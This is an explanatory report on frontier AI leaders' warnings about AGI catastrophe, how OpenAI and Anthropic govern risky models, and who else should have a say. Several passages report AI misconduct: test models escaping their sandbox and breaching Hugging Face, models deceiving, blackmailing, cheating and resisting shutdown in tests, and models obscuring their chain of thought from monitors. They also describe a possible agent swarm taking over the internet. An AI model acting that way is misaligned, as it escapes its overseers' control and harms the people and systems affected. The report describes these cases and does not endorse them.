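# AI leaders' warnings about AGI and the public's say in AI company decisions

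## The argument and the people it concerns

The heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly warned that these systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everyone, yet the companies continue to build them. Many people conclude that the companies should not decide alone how to proceed, but that does not settle who else should take part or what powers they should have. The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, each held back some of their work for safety reasons and asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

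### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. That is close to the wording in OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Companies and researchers do not agree on a definition, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may simply be using different ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared several. The earliest, from a 1997 work on international security, describes systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a five-level scale, on which a system reaches the lowest level by matching an unskilled person. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, wrote that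 OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft added a requirement that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models of their time. There are few of them. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

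A catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for the company's most dangerous models, "severe harm" starts when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" covers existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and Anthropic declines to tie the term to any statute. An accident that killed five thousand people would clearly meet the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* but might not meet Anthropic's. OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document, the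 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

Company leaders mostly cite three routes to such an outcome:

- Misuse: someone uses an AI system to do harm on a scale that was previously out of reach, for instance by making a biological weapon with only basic training.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot stop or correct it.
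- Concentration of power: whoever commands the most capable systems gains an advantage over everyone else that elections, courts and rival states can no longer check.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, could hasten all three. OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for it, which is met when a jump between model generations takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a system that fully shares human intentions if its abilities far exceeded what they can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on their proposals.

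### Who decides today

A company makes at least three decisions about a new model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls these stages research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between each stage and the next. The public directly sees only the last stage. The risk can start before release, since a model may escape its test environment and thieves may steal an unreleased model.

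OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a person he designates, including the decision to accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders studies the test results and makes recommendations. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the committee, along with the full board, has authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Some of these rules may change, since in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models had begun to approach or cross the thresholds in it, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

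Anthropic's arrangement differs in that some decisions need approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that the company designed to have no financial interest in it. Ordinarily, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to train or release in light of it, then inform the board and the trust. Both bodies must approve if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway.

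Recent decisions followed this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei calls this approach pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in Tech Trenches, accepts that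 Anthropic probably did move something, since the company had already disclosed a delay in its filing to investors. But it points out that nobody outside the company can check either date, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough to resume. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, and it applies equally to a pause made in good faith.

Governments take part unevenly. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has its AI Act, but Congress has yet to pass a national framework. President Trump has called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Lehane, who wants Congress to act, concedes that the laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

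### The argument in two forms

People who say that AI companies should not be left to themselves often mix up two arguments. Both start from insider warnings, but the warnings play a different role in each. An insider warning is a public statement in which a current or former leader or employee of an AI company says its technology could cause a catastrophe.

The first treats a warning as expert testimony:

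1. The people who lead and staff frontier AI companies know the technology better than almost anyone else.
2. Many of them say that it could cause a catastrophe.
3. When people who know a technology well call it dangerous, their word is evidence that it is.
4. A society may govern a danger this large on credible evidence, without waiting for proof.
5. The danger from advanced AI is therefore credible enough to govern.

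The second treats a warning as something closer to an admission:

1. Frontier AI companies make decisions that expose people everywhere to some risk of catastrophe.
2. Their leaders believe this and go ahead.
3. The companies profit from going ahead.
4. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to the risk and cannot get out of its way.
5. Those who knowingly expose everyone to a grave risk, and profit from it, should not be the only ones to decide about it.
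6. The companies should therefore not decide alone.

The second form is more common in newspapers. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in The Indian Express after an Anthropic employee resigned in protest, ask why companies that think their own products have consequences for civilization still decide how fast to proceed. In Daily Maverick, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley builds on a remark by the technology critic Tristan Harris that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris's remark relies on premise 4. Whether a lack of consent gives the public a claim is a question for political theory, since many ordinary activities put strangers at some risk without their consent.

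Premise 3 is easy to support. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Premise 2 needs more care, because the companies have an explanation for going ahead. According to Anthropic's policy, if one developer stopped to add protections while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. But Sharma and Monalisa write that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. If the companies' explanation is right, it may excuse a company for continuing, but it does not obviously show that the company should be the one to judge whether the excuse is valid.

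Doubts about the leaders' forecasts weaken the first form of the argument more than the second. If insider warnings are poor evidence, because the speakers want attention or investment or because they are experts in building AI and not in forecasting disasters, then premise 3 of the first form is doubtful. But consider a landlord who believes that the boiler in his building has a one in ten chance of exploding this winter and who keeps it running because repairs would cost him rent. He is no engineer, and his figure may be worthless. A tenant can ignore the figure and still hold that the landlord should not be the only person to decide about the boiler. The second form likewise relies on what the leaders believe and do, and much less on their skill as forecasters.

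It still needs some facts. If an engineer showed that the boiler could not explode, the tenants could complain about little more than the landlord's character. Premise 1 requires that a risk exists, but the evidence for it can come from sources other than the leaders' statements. In the summer of 2026, for example, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it is evidence that does not depend on what anyone at OpenAI believes about extinction. A person who rejects the risk altogether, as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang does when he speaks of "doomsday narratives", has grounds to reject both forms. If the leaders privately do not believe their own warnings, premise 2 fails, and a critic would have to argue instead that they ought to have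 known.

A person can also accept that AI is dangerous and want the companies to handle the danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, says that the companies should manage any safety risks. The first form of the argument allows for this position, because it concludes only that someone should govern the danger.

OpenAI itself has partly accepted the second conclusion. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that whether and how to proceed toward fully autonomous self-improvement must depend in part on "informed democratic choices".

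### Who might speak for the public

"Not alone" leaves open who else should have a say. An outside voice is a person or body that takes part in a company's decisions or checks them without working for the company or owning it. That voice could come from several places.

Unlike most people, independent experts can follow the technical evidence. Americans in one survey trusted them more than industry or the federal government to set limits on AI, as Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. But nobody elects these experts. Journalists have no formal standing and mostly work from outside the companies, though the public often learns of a company's decisions through them. The Wall Street Journal, for example, broke the news that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

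A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen to mirror the population, who learn about a question, discuss it and then recommend or decide. Snohomish County in Washington State has held a civic assembly on AI, and Utah has run panels. Rose, who works at IBM and formerly worked on public consultation at Meta, proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out how to meet them. Values and engineering are harder to separate when the question is whether to train a model that may not be safe.

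Trustees have a defined role in a company's legal structure and owe their duty to a purpose or to the public rather than to investors. Anthropic's trust is the main example. Elected governments have the best claim to a mandate and are the only option that can force an unwilling company to comply. But trust in them is low, and most of the people a catastrophe would affect cannot vote in the country where the company is based.

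### Five levels of participation

Choosing a candidate settles little until one knows what that candidate may do. The possibilities run from weak to strong.

| Level | What the outside voice may do | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Learn what the company has found or decided | A label on a packet of biscuits lists the allergens |
| Advise | Give an opinion that the company may ignore | A head teacher asks parents about a new timetable, then sets it herself |
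| Inspect | Look at the evidence first-hand and report on it | A surveyor goes through a house and writes up the damp for the buyer |
| Block | Stop a plan, without choosing what replaces it | One of two joint account holders refuses to sign for a withdrawal |
| Decide | Make the choice | A jury returns a verdict |

The same body can have different levels of power over different matters. Anthropic only informs its trust about most risk reports, but the trust can block when the company's case depends on what competitors are doing. Since April 2026, the trust can also call for an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's published policy history (2026).

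The public is mostly at the first level. Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei writes in the company's 2026 Public Benefit Report that it owes the public "an honest accounting" of its work. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases, with redactions where it thinks necessary. Its framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group seek advice from independent experts but doesn't require it to.

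Dario Amodei's proposals for federal law would go further up the scale. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that evaluators would inspect companies with access close to that of an employee, and that public authorities could block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally, if the risk were unacceptable. Altman and Brockman go to the top of the scale on one question. They say society should decide how far superintelligence should be allowed to surpass human intelligence, but their text leaves open how anyone would enforce that decision and what part governments would play.

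## What company leaders and staff have said

A headline such as "AI leaders warn of extinction" can refer to a forecast, a clause in a share prospectus or a remark about which risks nobody should take. Both forms of the argument depend on what the speakers claimed. Some of the warnings predate the companies the speakers now run.

### Before 2026

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no probability or date. In a second post soon afterwards, he asked governments to regulate the development of such AI by monitoring progress and requiring safeguards. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

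In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. The company feared that the last stretch toward AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help.

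In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign the letter. But all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the statement in May. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers, also signed it. The statement included no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could have signed it sincerely.

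Amodei became the most outspoken of the three. In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. That November he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people, including him, were making the decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

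### How Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei still opposed drastic measures. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in one country around 2027, and to consider them as a national security adviser would. He warns that the geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, or that terrorists might use them for destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too fast for societies to adjust.

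On loss of control, the first of these dangers, Amodei rejects the view that AI systems will simply do what their makers train them to do, because companies have already seen their models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. He also rejects the opposite view, that catastrophe is close to inevitable. On that view, power helps with almost any goal, so a system that learns to pursue many goals will also learn to pursue power. He thinks this argument about incentives is too loose to count as proof, and he adds that real models pick up many human-like motives from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He argues instead that models are unpredictable, that some of their odd behavior will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system this could be fatal. He calls this "a real risk with a measurable probability" but does not put a number on it.

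In January he asked for little more than voluntary steps by companies and "limited rules" from governments. He conceded that people who doubted the risks might be right, and said stronger action would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

Eight months later he decided that the evidence now existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

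He had largely foreseen the first of these, writing in January that the feedback loop between AI and AI research had already started and would speed up within months. The incident was new, and it probably explains more of the change.

He also explains why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models were then too weak to show the faults that mattered, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Studying those faults in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the faults, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason for waiting to slow down, but it implies that slowing down makes sense only once the models are capable enough to be dangerous.

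His plan has three steps: put outside evaluators inside each company, set common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

The internet warning is the easiest of his claims to check, because its deadline falls between March and September 2027. But he was forecasting what a swarm could do, so he would not be proved wrong if no such damage occurred by then. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would reach the "severe harm" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but fall far short of human extinction.

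### OpenAI's chief scientist

Pachocki (2026), who leads research at OpenAI, made a similar case in more technical terms six days before Amodei's essay. *An Alien Mind* explains why he doubts that any company can keep going at full speed. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Companies mostly train for it in two ways, and he finds a weakness in each.

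The first way uses another AI system to grade the model's behavior against written principles, and training rewards the model for good grades. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training never covered. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers unrelated to their task. The second way uses material that encourages the model to think like a well-behaved character. Intensive training on difficult goals can then weaken this tendency until the model uses decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

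Since neither method is reliable, companies need to see what a model is doing. OpenAI mainly does this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Training rewards only the outcome and neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

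He gives no probability of disaster, but he concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

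In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that researchers should not collectively choose a great acceleration. His best argument for building smarter models quickly is that people will need strong, well-behaved AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The essay is both a warning and an explanation of why OpenAI continues, much like the explanation in Anthropic's policy.

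### A resignation and two replies

On September 8, 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his statement that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that many executives soften their language in public, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

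He criticized the two companies for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake for civilization. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as careful. He urged researchers at the laboratories to consider calling for different conditions.

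Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had also left Anthropic seven months earlier with a warning that the "world is in peril", though he meant a series of connected crises and not just AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was repeating what others had said before. This time, two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon.

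Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence that might come out of recursive self-improvement, as City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes.

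Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said senior employees were generally more concerned than other employees. He also said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead. His post is good evidence of what people inside the two companies believe, but it does not document any particular act of negligence.

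In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI research, Nolan reports. The request was about pace, and signing it does not necessarily mean predicting extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

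### Altman and Musk respond

Altman had already said in July, on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, that AI development might have to slow down so that society could protect itself against new capabilities. He said the difficulty was doing this without it looking like collusion between laboratories or regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they are meant to restrain. OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), a Spanish report that collects his remarks, attributes his change of tone to the Hugging Face breach.

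Altman went further in a Fortune interview published on September 12, the day of Amodei's essay. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, asked him about people who speak of a 10% risk of catastrophe. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes him as saying that running a 10% risk of "killing everybody" by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". He was saying that nobody should take such a risk, not giving his own estimate of it, and he said that OpenAI had not taken one and would not. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* adds that he did not consider the company's current flagship dangerous on that scale. He agreed with Pachocki that no laboratory had solved alignment, and said he was nervous about rumors that rivals believed they had.

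Altman also asked for trust. He said that if safety required it, he would happily tell investors that OpenAI was about to act against their financial interest for the good of humanity. The promise included no way for outsiders to check it, and that week's news shows why they might want to. According to OKDIARIO, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models until it could make a safety case. Nolan reports that three days before Altman recorded the interview, the company had told reporters that it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28. Both statements may be true, since the pause could have come later or covered different models, but the public had no way to tell.

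Musk endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right." Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) called the day a rare moment of agreement among the heads of three competitors. Altman wrote that he too wanted to pace frontier AI development, and on September 14 he said that slowing down did not mean stopping. Amodei had said much the same about pacing.

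### What the figures measure

These warnings differ in the probabilities they give and the events they cover, though people often quote them together as if they were the same. Amodei's best-known figure comes from a conference in September 2025, where he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he meant anything from the destabilization of society and severe misuse to threats to human existence. Two years earlier, in a podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, he had given a range.

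| Speaker and date | Outcome | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization | 10–25% | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next ten years |
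| Marks, September 2026 | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Could" | Next few years |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents is able to take over the internet | "Could" | 6 to 12 months |

Only Hubinger gives a probability for a named outcome within a stated period. Amodei's 25% covers many disasters that people would survive, so although it is higher than Hubinger's figure, it does not show that Amodei is more pessimistic.

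The phrase that Altman rejected, a 10% chance by the end of the decade, seems to combine Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or only 3% to 5% by the end of the decade. The risk is probably not spread evenly, since it depends on systems that do not exist yet, but Hubinger did not say how much of it falls before 2030.

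None of these speakers published a calculation. The figures reflect how worried each speaker was, so the difference between 10% and 25% is too small to mean much.

### What the companies told investors

In the United States, a company must file a registration statement on Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the document contains a false statement about something material or leaves out something they needed to know.

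In its IPO filing of October 26, 2026, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without adequate safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. Its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. With recursive self-improvement, one model could pass its flaws on to the next in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

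Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the prospectus, found few, if any, precedents for a company warning investors that its technology might cause human extinction. That version had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the company's business. In it, Anthropic also told investors that models sometimes detect when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can establish.

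The legal liability makes the filing somewhat stronger evidence than a post on X. Companies are punished much more readily for hiding a material risk than for listing a remote one, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies public offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Companies also don't have to say how likely each risk is. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic considered catastrophe worth disclosing to people who might later sue, but not whether its managers think the chance is one in four or one in a thousand. Most of the passages end with possible harm to Anthropic's business, as the form requires.

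Other parts of the prospectus are more specific and fit awkwardly with Amodei's September essay. Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Reuters notes that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he called for pacing. This doesn't outright contradict Amodei, who had written that pacing would not halt progress, but investors and the public heard quite different emphases within a few weeks.

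Musk compared work on AI to "summoning the demon" as early as 2014, but his company SpaceX gave the dangers of advanced AI much less attention than Anthropic did. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public earlier in the year than Anthropic. Its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing, lists delays to its Starship rocket first among the risk factors. The AI risks that follow soon afterwards would be familiar to any internet company: privacy law, harmful content, and investigations into allegations that its products made sexualized images of real people and children. SpaceX also warns that chatbot modes named "Spicy" and "Unhinged" could damage its reputation. Its risk factors of all kinds fill 38 pages, compared with Anthropic's 93, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. OpenAI submitted an S-1 confidentially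 in June, and Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026.

### Leaders who reject the warnings

Several people with comparable knowledge of the industry think the danger is imaginary or greatly overstated. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being negative and "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has made the most developed case for this view. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea that AI threatens humanity was "complete B.S."

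LeCun makes two arguments. The first is that current AI systems, which learn mainly from text, lack an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. He also said that nobody yet had a design for a machine as smart as a house cat. This argument has proved a poor guide to what such systems can do. In September 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. His second argument, which he set out with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, does not depend on how capable AI is. They argued that humans want to dominate one another because evolution made them social animals who compete for rank, and that a machine will have no such drive unless someone builds it in. This is a serious answer to stories about machines that crave power, but a weaker one to Pachocki and Amodei, who worry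 about a system that does harm in pursuit of a task it was given, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, accepts that the technology is extremely capable. According to Axios, he was among those who spoke of the arrival of AGI in September 2026. He disagrees with others about how dangerous AI is and who should be allowed to build it. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should make it. Huang said it should instead be developed in the open, where others can examine it, and not "in a dark room". Because he sells to every company in the race and would lose business in a general slowdown, his audience has reason to be as cautious about his reassurances as he recommends being about other people's alarm.

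### Where the leaders agree and where they differ

Within one week in September 2026, Pachocki, Altman, Hubinger and Marks all acknowledged that nobody can yet reliably align the systems the companies expect to build. This is the best-supported point in the record. It comes from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and from executives as well as researchers. They can also judge the present state of their own work much better than the odds of extinction.

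The leaders' requests have changed more than their fears. Altman wanted regulation in 2015, while the 2023 statement called only for treating the risk as a priority. Amodei wanted limited rules in January 2026, and by mid-September he, Altman and Musk all favored a slower pace of development. Amodei's published estimate of the odds of disaster hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. This fits the reasons he gives for his change in position, which concern how soon the danger might come and whether more time would help.

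Amodei and Pachocki still disagree about recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that companies must pursue it very carefully, "if at all", while Pachocki treats it as the center of OpenAI's research and asks how to keep people involved. Neither refuses to pursue it, and Anthropic also uses its models to build their successors.

They also differ on how much harm is tolerable and who should have the technology. In October Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He gave hacks and scams as examples, and excluded "really catastrophic risk" such as a serious loss of control, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. In July he had said he was terrified of a world where real fears about AI became a reason to let only a small group have it. Amodei puts more weight on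 what terrorists or dictators could do with powerful systems. Altman's view on this question is closer to Huang's than to Amodei's, although Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace.

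## How much a warning from an interested party proves

The first form of the argument treats insider warnings as expert testimony, but many of these experts stand to make money from the technology they warn about. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is weak evidence of a fire, even though it would also go off in a real one.

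### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe. The head of an AI company then gives a warning that requires no sacrifice from him. The reader thinks he would be 80% likely to give it if the danger were real. But a warning might also impress investors, so she thinks he would be 50% likely to give it even if there were no danger.

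In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the danger would be real in 50, and 40 of those would produce a warning. Of the other 950, 475 would also produce a warning. So 40 of the 515 warnings would be true, or about 8%. A warning should therefore raise the reader's estimate that the danger is real from 5% to about 8%.

Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who gives up her career to make it. Few people would do that even if the danger were real, and hardly anyone would if it weren't, so the reader puts the chance of such a warning at 40% in the first case and, say, 5% in the second. Of the 1,000 cases, 20 now produce a true warning and about 47 a false one, so the reader should put the chance that the danger is real at about 30%.

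The costly warning is rarer than the cheap one even when the danger is real, but it is much stronger evidence. What counts is the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.6 for the cheap warning (80 to 50) and 8 for the costly one (40 to 5). By Bayes' theorem, the odds after hearing a warning are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Where a reader ends up also depends on where she started:

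| Belief before any warning | After the cheap warning | After the costly warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 8% | 30% |
| 50% | 62% | 89% |

Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a resignation like Jacob Coxon's counts as evidence and still disagree about the danger. Someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% hardly needs the warning, because that risk would justify precautions in any other industry. Warnings matter most for people whose initial estimates are much lower, but warnings that require little sacrifice from the speaker do little to change those estimates.

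Most objections to insider warnings amount to saying that the speakers would talk this way even if there were no danger.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might kill everyone is also telling people how powerful the product is. In February 2026, The Independent called this a marketing tactic that the company can follow with a request for more money. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly called the way OpenAI presents its own accidents "the sales pitch" in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* (2026).

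In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that if fear sold AI, more executives would use fear to sell it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and their chief executives typically said that AI would do enormous good and that its risks were manageable. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years, and its chief executive is one of the industry's best-known optimists.

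This is decent evidence that warnings are not a standard sales technique, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. That is because a young company that needs investors to cover years of losses has more to gain from talk of world-changing power than Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants them.

The fears also predate the products. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls the months he spent more than a decade ago with people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who expected AI to wipe out humanity unless someone built in very specific safeguards. Their figurehead was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. O'Connell did not believe them, but they clearly had no chatbot to sell. Altman also wrote his first blog post on the subject before OpenAI existed.

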